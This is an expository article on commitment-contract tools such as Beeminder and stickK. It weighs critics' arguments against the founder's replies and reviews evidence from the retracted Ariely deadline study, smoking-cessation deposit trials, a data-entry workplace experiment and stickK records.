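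If the acting self knows more, its reluctance may be evidence that the goal is bad. The Sinceriously blogger couldn't do what a thesis advisor asked and blamed akrasia. The blogger later decided that the advisor, and perhaps graduate school, had been a bad choice, which was clear only when facing the work. Taylor describes losing motivation for projects and struggling to say why, then finding the reasons for quitting easy to list a year later. Taylor's explanation is that people in conflict with themselves suppress any consideration that seems unvirtuous.

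Sinceriously argues that someone who obeys a threat doesn't have to ask what they want, what they have and how best to use it. Each beeminded task, in this view, is practice at suppressing those questions, so the user gets worse at answering them. Some LessWrong users add that the overruled part of the mind loses trust and resists harder next time. Another commenter borrowed an argument from decision theory that an agent who reliably ignores threats will receive fewer of them, but conceded that the part of a person that wants to stay in bed watching television probably isn't following a long-term policy.

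*Don't torture your future self*, an essay by a former enthusiast for such tricks, argues that when people put off their taxes despite the penalty for late filing, punishment has already failed, and adding more just makes them feel worse. It recommends hiring an accountant or, for exercise, finding a kind they enjoy.

Hyperbolic discounting explains why a small immediate fine can succeed where a larger but later one has failed. But the fine might also make people dislike the task more. Howard, who recommends fines, agrees that people grow more averse to an action each time it feels bad.

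### Commitment by investment

Taylor's alternative is to look for investments that are worth making only if you follow through. Someone who expects to lift weights about twice a week for a year might buy home gym equipment. Before buying, they should ask whether they expect to use it, and whether they would then be better off than if they had done nothing. If either answer is no, they should reconsider. Taylor counts the possible waste of money as a cost of the plan, not as a punishment.

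Suppose the equipment costs $500 and each session is worth $10 to the buyer, so a year of two sessions a week is worth $1,040. If there is a 40% chance that they will keep it up, and they will otherwise never start, the expected benefit is $416 and they shouldn't buy. An 80% chance raises the expected benefit to $832, which makes the equipment worth buying.

This method is a good way to find out whether someone believes their own resolution, but it does less to help them keep it. Once they have paid, the $500 is gone whether they exercise or not, so the purchase helps mainly by making exercise more convenient, though Taylor adds that it may also change how they see themselves. Someone who has abandoned every previous exercise plan should estimate a low chance of success, and by this method should not buy. If a weekly pledge could raise that chance from 40% to 80%, the gym would become a sensible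 purchase, so the two approaches can work together.

### Reeves's replies

Reeves answered Sinceriously on Beeminder's forum, and his most practical reply was that a Beeminder user is never committed for more than the coming week. Someone who discovers that graduate school is a mistake can end the goal and be free in seven days. The acting self's knowledge isn't lost either, because on Sunday the user can remember how Thursday felt. Taylor's account of quitting projects is a problem for this reply, because a person who can't yet put their reasons into words may keep renewing the commitment each week, long after they should have stopped.

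Reeves also tells people to commit only to what they are certain they want. To pass Beeminder's Want-Can-Will Test, users must know they want to do something, know they can, and know from experience that they won't. The test rules out many bad goals, but the unhappy graduate student might well have passed it at the start.

Reeves gave another LessWrong critic a more modest reply, suggesting that the line be treated as a minimum. A writer who hopes to do an hour a day could commit to ten minutes and rely on gentler methods for the rest. If those methods work, the writer stays far above the line, and the pledge matters only if they fail. The critic thought this might be right but worried that the coercion would "leak" through even as a fallback. The approach also wouldn't suit edge-skaters, who would do their ten minutes at 11:45 p.m. and stop.

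In 2022 Beeminder collected answers from its users. One had just realized, six days before some exams, that it would have been too late to do the 135 hours of study Beeminder had already got them to do. Another argued that if Beeminder is blackmail, so are library fines and parking tickets. This doesn't answer Taylor's objection, because those penalties protect other people, and Taylor accepts enforcement between different people. Reeves worried that he was in an echo chamber and challenged the critics to say concretely how else to bring short-term and long-term selves into agreement. Taylor's home gym is one answer, at least for people who can predict their own behavior.

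### What the two sides disagree about

One dispute is over whether people judge better when the consequences aren't immediate. Reeves assumes that immediate consequences compromise a person's judgment, while the critics think people also learn something from facing them. The grocery study can't settle this because it doesn't show which choice serves people better.

They also make different predictions about long use. If threats wear down a person's sense of what they want, long-term users should have trouble telling which goals to drop. Yorgey's review after four years shows no sign of this, but anyone whom Beeminder harmed would probably have left without writing one. Howard saw a mild version of the problem in himself. He told LessWrong readers that he had become almost too able to follow through, and kept up time-consuming daily habits that did little for him. But he thought his earlier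 plans had been just as bad, and that he had never carried them out long enough to notice. The penalty on Forfeit, for example, helped him keep a daily journal for a couple of months, which was long enough for him to conclude that journaling did nothing for him and stop.

In much of the rest of the argument, the two sides are describing different people. Reeves concedes that some users mistake a bad goal for akrasia, and that their motivation problem disappears when they change the goal. He says these people are then horrified by Beeminder because it could have hidden the real problem. The LessWrong critic also concedes that some friends thrive on coercion. Taylor objects mainly to ambitious use, and habitually records nicotine use without promising to cut down, which is much like having a Beeminder goal with a flat line.

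Yorgey and the Sinceriously blogger were both graduate students who struggled to make themselves work. Yorgey used Beeminder to finish and was glad of it, while the blogger came to think the work hadn't been worth doing. Both had felt the same reluctance, so neither could have judged from that feeling whether the work was worthwhile.

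## What trials and site records show about staking money on goals

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of Beeminder itself. Reeves asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes literature reviews, for scientific evidence on how well Beeminder works. The review, which he posted on Beeminder's blog, relied on studies of other schemes, some much more similar to Beeminder than others.

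### The retracted study of deadlines

In 2002, behavioral scientist Dan Ariely, now at Duke University, and Klaus Wertenbroch of the business school INSEAD reported that people work better with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they choose themselves. They ran one experiment with 99 professionals who wrote three short papers for a course at MIT, and another with 60 students who were paid to proofread three documents over three weeks. Among the students, those with a single deadline at the end did worst. The paper became the best-known study of deadlines and procrastination, and its results fit Beeminder's use of daily deadlines.

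In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2025), the economists Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people. They paid 20 cents for each error found and deducted $2 for each day a document was late, so anyone who chose an early deadline was entering a small commitment contract. About nine in ten of the people who could set their own deadlines did so. But neither chosen nor imposed deadlines measurably changed errors found, lateness or earnings.

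In a replication published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026, Hyndman and Bisin described the effect of spaced deadlines as negligible. The original paper had reported a gap of 2.5 standard deviations between spaced deadlines and a single final one, which is larger than the average height difference between men and women. With about 41 people in each group, the replication could easily have missed a benefit smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

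Hyndman had asked for the original data in 2006 and received spreadsheets from Ariely's MIT email address. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who run Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect studies, later analyzed them. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they reported that 18 of the 20 people with only a final deadline had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart. People who did well on one document were hardly more likely to do well on the next, whereas in the replication, people's scores on the different documents were closely related. The three researchers concluded that someone had fabricated the data or severely tampered with them.

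In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, Data Colada examined the grades from the MIT course. A simple formula explained every final grade in the group with imposed deadlines and 36 of the 49 in the group that chose its own. The other 13 grades differed from the formula's by a whole number of points, between 4 and 20. Twelve of those differences favored the claim that students who spread out their own deadlines did better. The statistics in an earlier draft of the paper matched the formula's grades, so Data Colada inferred that someone had altered the 13 grades after a reviewer asked for evidence on this point.

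Data Colada did not say who had altered the data. The spreadsheets listed Ariely as the last person to save them, and Data Colada believes Wertenbroch never had access to them. Ariely had earlier argued that the files might not contain the actual data, but Data Colada could reproduce the paper's averages from them.

Wertenbroch found the evidence convincing and asked for a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, wrote that he had recently learned of "serious anomalies" in the data, that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory, and that he would cooperate with the journal. In a later video he said that the data could not be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

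Reeves admitted on Beeminder's blog that he was still "kind of defending the paper" two years earlier, writing that it seemed like solid research despite Ariely's involvement. He now points to studies unconnected to Ariely, including trials with smokers and data-entry workers.

In response, Wertenbroch said the replication confirmed that people want to commit themselves in advance, but not that doing so helps them. Hyndman and Bisin also cite two experiments in which intermediate deadlines made things worse. In one, people could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could pace themselves, but about 40% did when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Beeminder is less strict, because a user who has a bad week can pay and carry on. Still, these results count against Reeves's argument that a distant goal has to become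 a daily one.

### Deposits and rewards for quitting smoking

Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, recruited 2,538 smokers among employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their friends and relatives. They assigned some at random to usual care and offered others about $800 for quitting. The rest could join a deposit contract, in which they put down $150 of their own money and got it back with another $650 if they quit. Participants had to prove they had quit with saliva or urine tests, and anyone who sent no sample counted as a smoker.

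| Program | Accepted the offer | Quit for six months, among everyone assigned | Quit for six months, among those who accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | no offer to accept | 6.0% | |
| Reward | 90.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Deposit and reward | 13.7% | 10.2% | 52.3% |

The second-to-last column compares groups that differ only by chance, so it shows what an employer could expect from offering each program. Rewards did better there because most people refused to risk a deposit. Deposits appear three times as effective as rewards in the last column, but that column compares the determined minority who accepted deposits with nearly everyone who was offered rewards.

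An individual considering a deposit wants to know how much it would help someone willing to make one. If the offer made no difference to people who turned it down, the 13.7% who accepted must account for the whole 4.2-point advantage over usual care. Dividing 4.2 by 0.137 gives them a benefit of about 31 points. Halpern and colleagues estimate 30.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.0 to 50.6. Since 52.3% of the people who made a deposit quit, about 22% would have quit anyway by that estimate. That is more than three times the rate under usual care, so these people were already unusually likely to quit, but the deposit still seems to have helped them a lot.

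Halpern and colleagues also estimated that, among people who would have accepted either, deposits produced a quit rate 13.2 percentage points higher than rewards did. Deposits stay ahead unless the people who accept them have more than 12.5 times the odds of quitting that other smokers have. On Beeminder's blog, Reeves found that threshold reassuringly high, but the researchers' best estimate of the ratio was 9.4, and its confidence interval reached 23. The advantage over rewards is much less certain than the advantage over usual care.

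The deposit program also differed from Beeminder in offering a $650 prize. Reeves responded that people without a sponsor to reward them can always find someone to collect penalties.

### A deposit account with no prize

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a scheme closer to Beeminder, in which smokers could lose their own money and win nothing. A bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered 781 smokers a savings account that paid no interest. After six months, customers who passed a urine test got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. They deposited about $11 on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

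Six months after the contracts ended, when nobody could gain money by cheating, the researchers gave a surprise test to everyone they could find. Smokers who had been offered a contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. This was an increase of more than a third.

The deposits probably don't explain the whole increase in quitting. Even a gain of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people would mean about 27 extra quitters, but only 21 of the 83 people who signed up passed the 12-month test. Either the offer prompted some smokers to quit without signing, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or chance inflated an estimate that was only just statistically significant.

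The bank also sent a collector each week to most people who signed up, and the visits may have helped as much as the money. When smokers had to take their deposits to a branch themselves, only 4% joined. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

### Office workers who chose a penalty

Many Beeminder goals concern steady work rather than an addiction. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month experiment with data-entry workers in Mysore, India, who earned 0.03 rupees for each field they typed correctly. On randomly chosen days, the workers could set a target. If they missed it, they earned half the usual rate for that day's typing. Someone who typed 4,900 fields would normally earn 147 rupees, but with a target of 5,000 they would get 73.50. Workers got no bonus for meeting the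 target, so their only reason to set one was to make themselves work.

Kaur and colleagues gave 102 workers the option of setting a target, and the workers used it 36% of the time. The researchers estimated that setting a target raised output by 6%, as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have. Averaged over all the times workers had the option, the gain was about 2%. The same people worked both with and without the option, so differences in motivation between workers can't explain the result.

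The experiment also tested whether the people who chose targets were the ones who needed them. Workers were paid weekly and produced 8% more on payday than at the start of the pay week. Those whose output rose more than average as payday approached were 49% more likely to choose targets. This link grew stronger with experience, which suggests that people learned whether the penalty was useful to them.

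Workers were about as keen to set a target on the morning itself as the evening before, although hyperbolic discounting predicts they would be keener the evening before, when the effort was further off. Kaur and colleagues suggest that by morning the workers knew more about their commute and the speed of the network, so setting a target was less risky. Taylor objects to early commitment for the same reason.

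In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues estimated people's actual and perceived self-control problems in a gym experiment with 1,248 people, and examined how both related to taking up a commitment contract. If people sign for reasons other than self-control problems, such as overconfidence, a contract may mainly cost them money.

The data on the Mindanao smokers give some support to that worry. Of those who signed up, 74% had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined, but only 35% of those who signed up passed the six-month test. Someone sure of success has little reason to fear the penalty, so people can sign up out of too much confidence as well as too little.

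### What stickK's records can show

The review Reeves obtained from Deep Research describes an analysis of more than 10,000 weight-loss contracts on stickK. According to this summary, which may contain errors, users who staked money lost 0.25% to 0.33% more of their body weight per week than users who staked nothing. For a 200-pound person, that is an extra half to two thirds of a pound a week.

Users decided for themselves whether to stake money, so the difference in success rates doesn't show that the money worked. Suppose stakes have no effect, and that determined people succeed 60% of the time and half-hearted people 20%. If 80% of those who stake money are determined, compared with 30% of those who don't, the success rates will be 52% and 32%, and the stakes will appear to have added 20 percentage points.

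This distortion can be large. In Halpern and colleagues' trial, deposits beat rewards by 35 points among people who accepted the program they were offered, but the estimated advantage fell to 13 points after the researchers adjusted for who had accepted. Reeves called the stickK comparison "hopelessly confounded" on Beeminder's blog and accused stickK of deliberately misleading customers about the confounding in its marketing.

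StickK users whose weight nobody verified reported losing more weight than those who had a referee or sent photographs of their weigh-ins. Some may have lied to keep their money. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since users chose whether to be checked. But exaggeration seems more plausible, because it is hard to see why going unchecked would make people lose more weight.

Reeves had raised the same problem in 2015, when he complained about competitors who advertised that something like 80% of people who risk money succeed. The figure could mean that 80% "either succeed or cheat and pretend to." The same doubt would apply to Beeminder's success rates for goals where users enter their own numbers. The smoking trials avoided this problem by testing for nicotine.

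### Who is willing to sign up

In June 2014, in the forum thread *the type of person who uses beeminder*, Reeves estimated that nearly 1% of people would suit the service. He multiplied the shares of the population that he thought had each of five necessary traits:

95% × 50% × 33% × 50% × 10% = 0.8%

The traits were being akratic, being ambitious, knowing the limits of one's motivation, having the integrity not to cheat, and enjoying data. He called the numbers "mostly made-up" when he published the estimate on Beeminder's blog.

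Reeves based the third number on an early report on the Indian data-entry workers and on Ainslie's pigeons, about 30% of which used a commitment device when they had one. But in the later, fuller account of the data-entry experiment, workers set a target on 36% of occasions, which doesn't show how many of them understood their own limits.

Requiring people to enjoy data cuts the estimate to a tenth. Without that requirement, the estimate is about 8%, not far below the 11% and 14% of smokers who accepted deposit contracts. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, especially as Halpern and colleagues had recruited people already interested in quitting.

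The size of the deposit probably matters too. Halpern and colleagues recommended testing deposits smaller than $150, hoping more people would accept them. Beeminder's usual first pledge of $5 should put off fewer people, but it may also change their behavior less.

### What happens when the contract ends

In both smoking trials, about half of those who had quit at six months failed to show that they were still abstinent at twelve. In Mindanao, 15 of the 29 successful customers did not pass the second test. One woman worked in a go-go bar where people were always offering her cigarettes. She resisted while her savings were at risk and stayed off cigarettes for a year, but then relapsed. She told the researchers that the incentive had disappeared when the program ended.

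By twelve months, the deposit groups in the American trial no longer had a clear advantage over usual care, though the reward groups did. Some of the apparent relapse may be due to missing data. Once the payments stopped, fewer of the people who said they had quit sent in a sample, and the researchers counted anyone who didn't send one as a smoker. By self-report, all the incentive programs still did better than usual care.

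Weight-loss contracts also seem to have mostly temporary effects. According to the Deep Research review, about half of the participants with a contract in a 16-week trial met their targets, compared with 10% of the control group, but most of the benefit disappeared within a few months of the contract's end.

Longer contracts may help people meet their goals. In *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts*, Bhattacharya, Garber and Goldhaber-Fiebert (2015) encouraged more than 4,000 people who wanted an exercise contract to choose a length of either 8 or 20 weeks, assigned at random. Those encouraged to choose the longer contract tended to do so, and were more likely to meet their exercise goals and to sign another contract when the first expired. But Bhattacharya and colleagues showed that, in theory, such encouragement can leave people worse off even when it gets them to exercise.

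Reeves's answer to relapse is "obviously you can't let the commitment contract end!" He borrows the behavioral scientist Katy Milkman's comparison of commitment devices to insulin, which patients with diabetes have to keep taking. But he adds that plenty of users say they have formed a habit and no longer need Beeminder. The smoking contracts ran for only six months, so neither trial tested the open-ended use he recommends.
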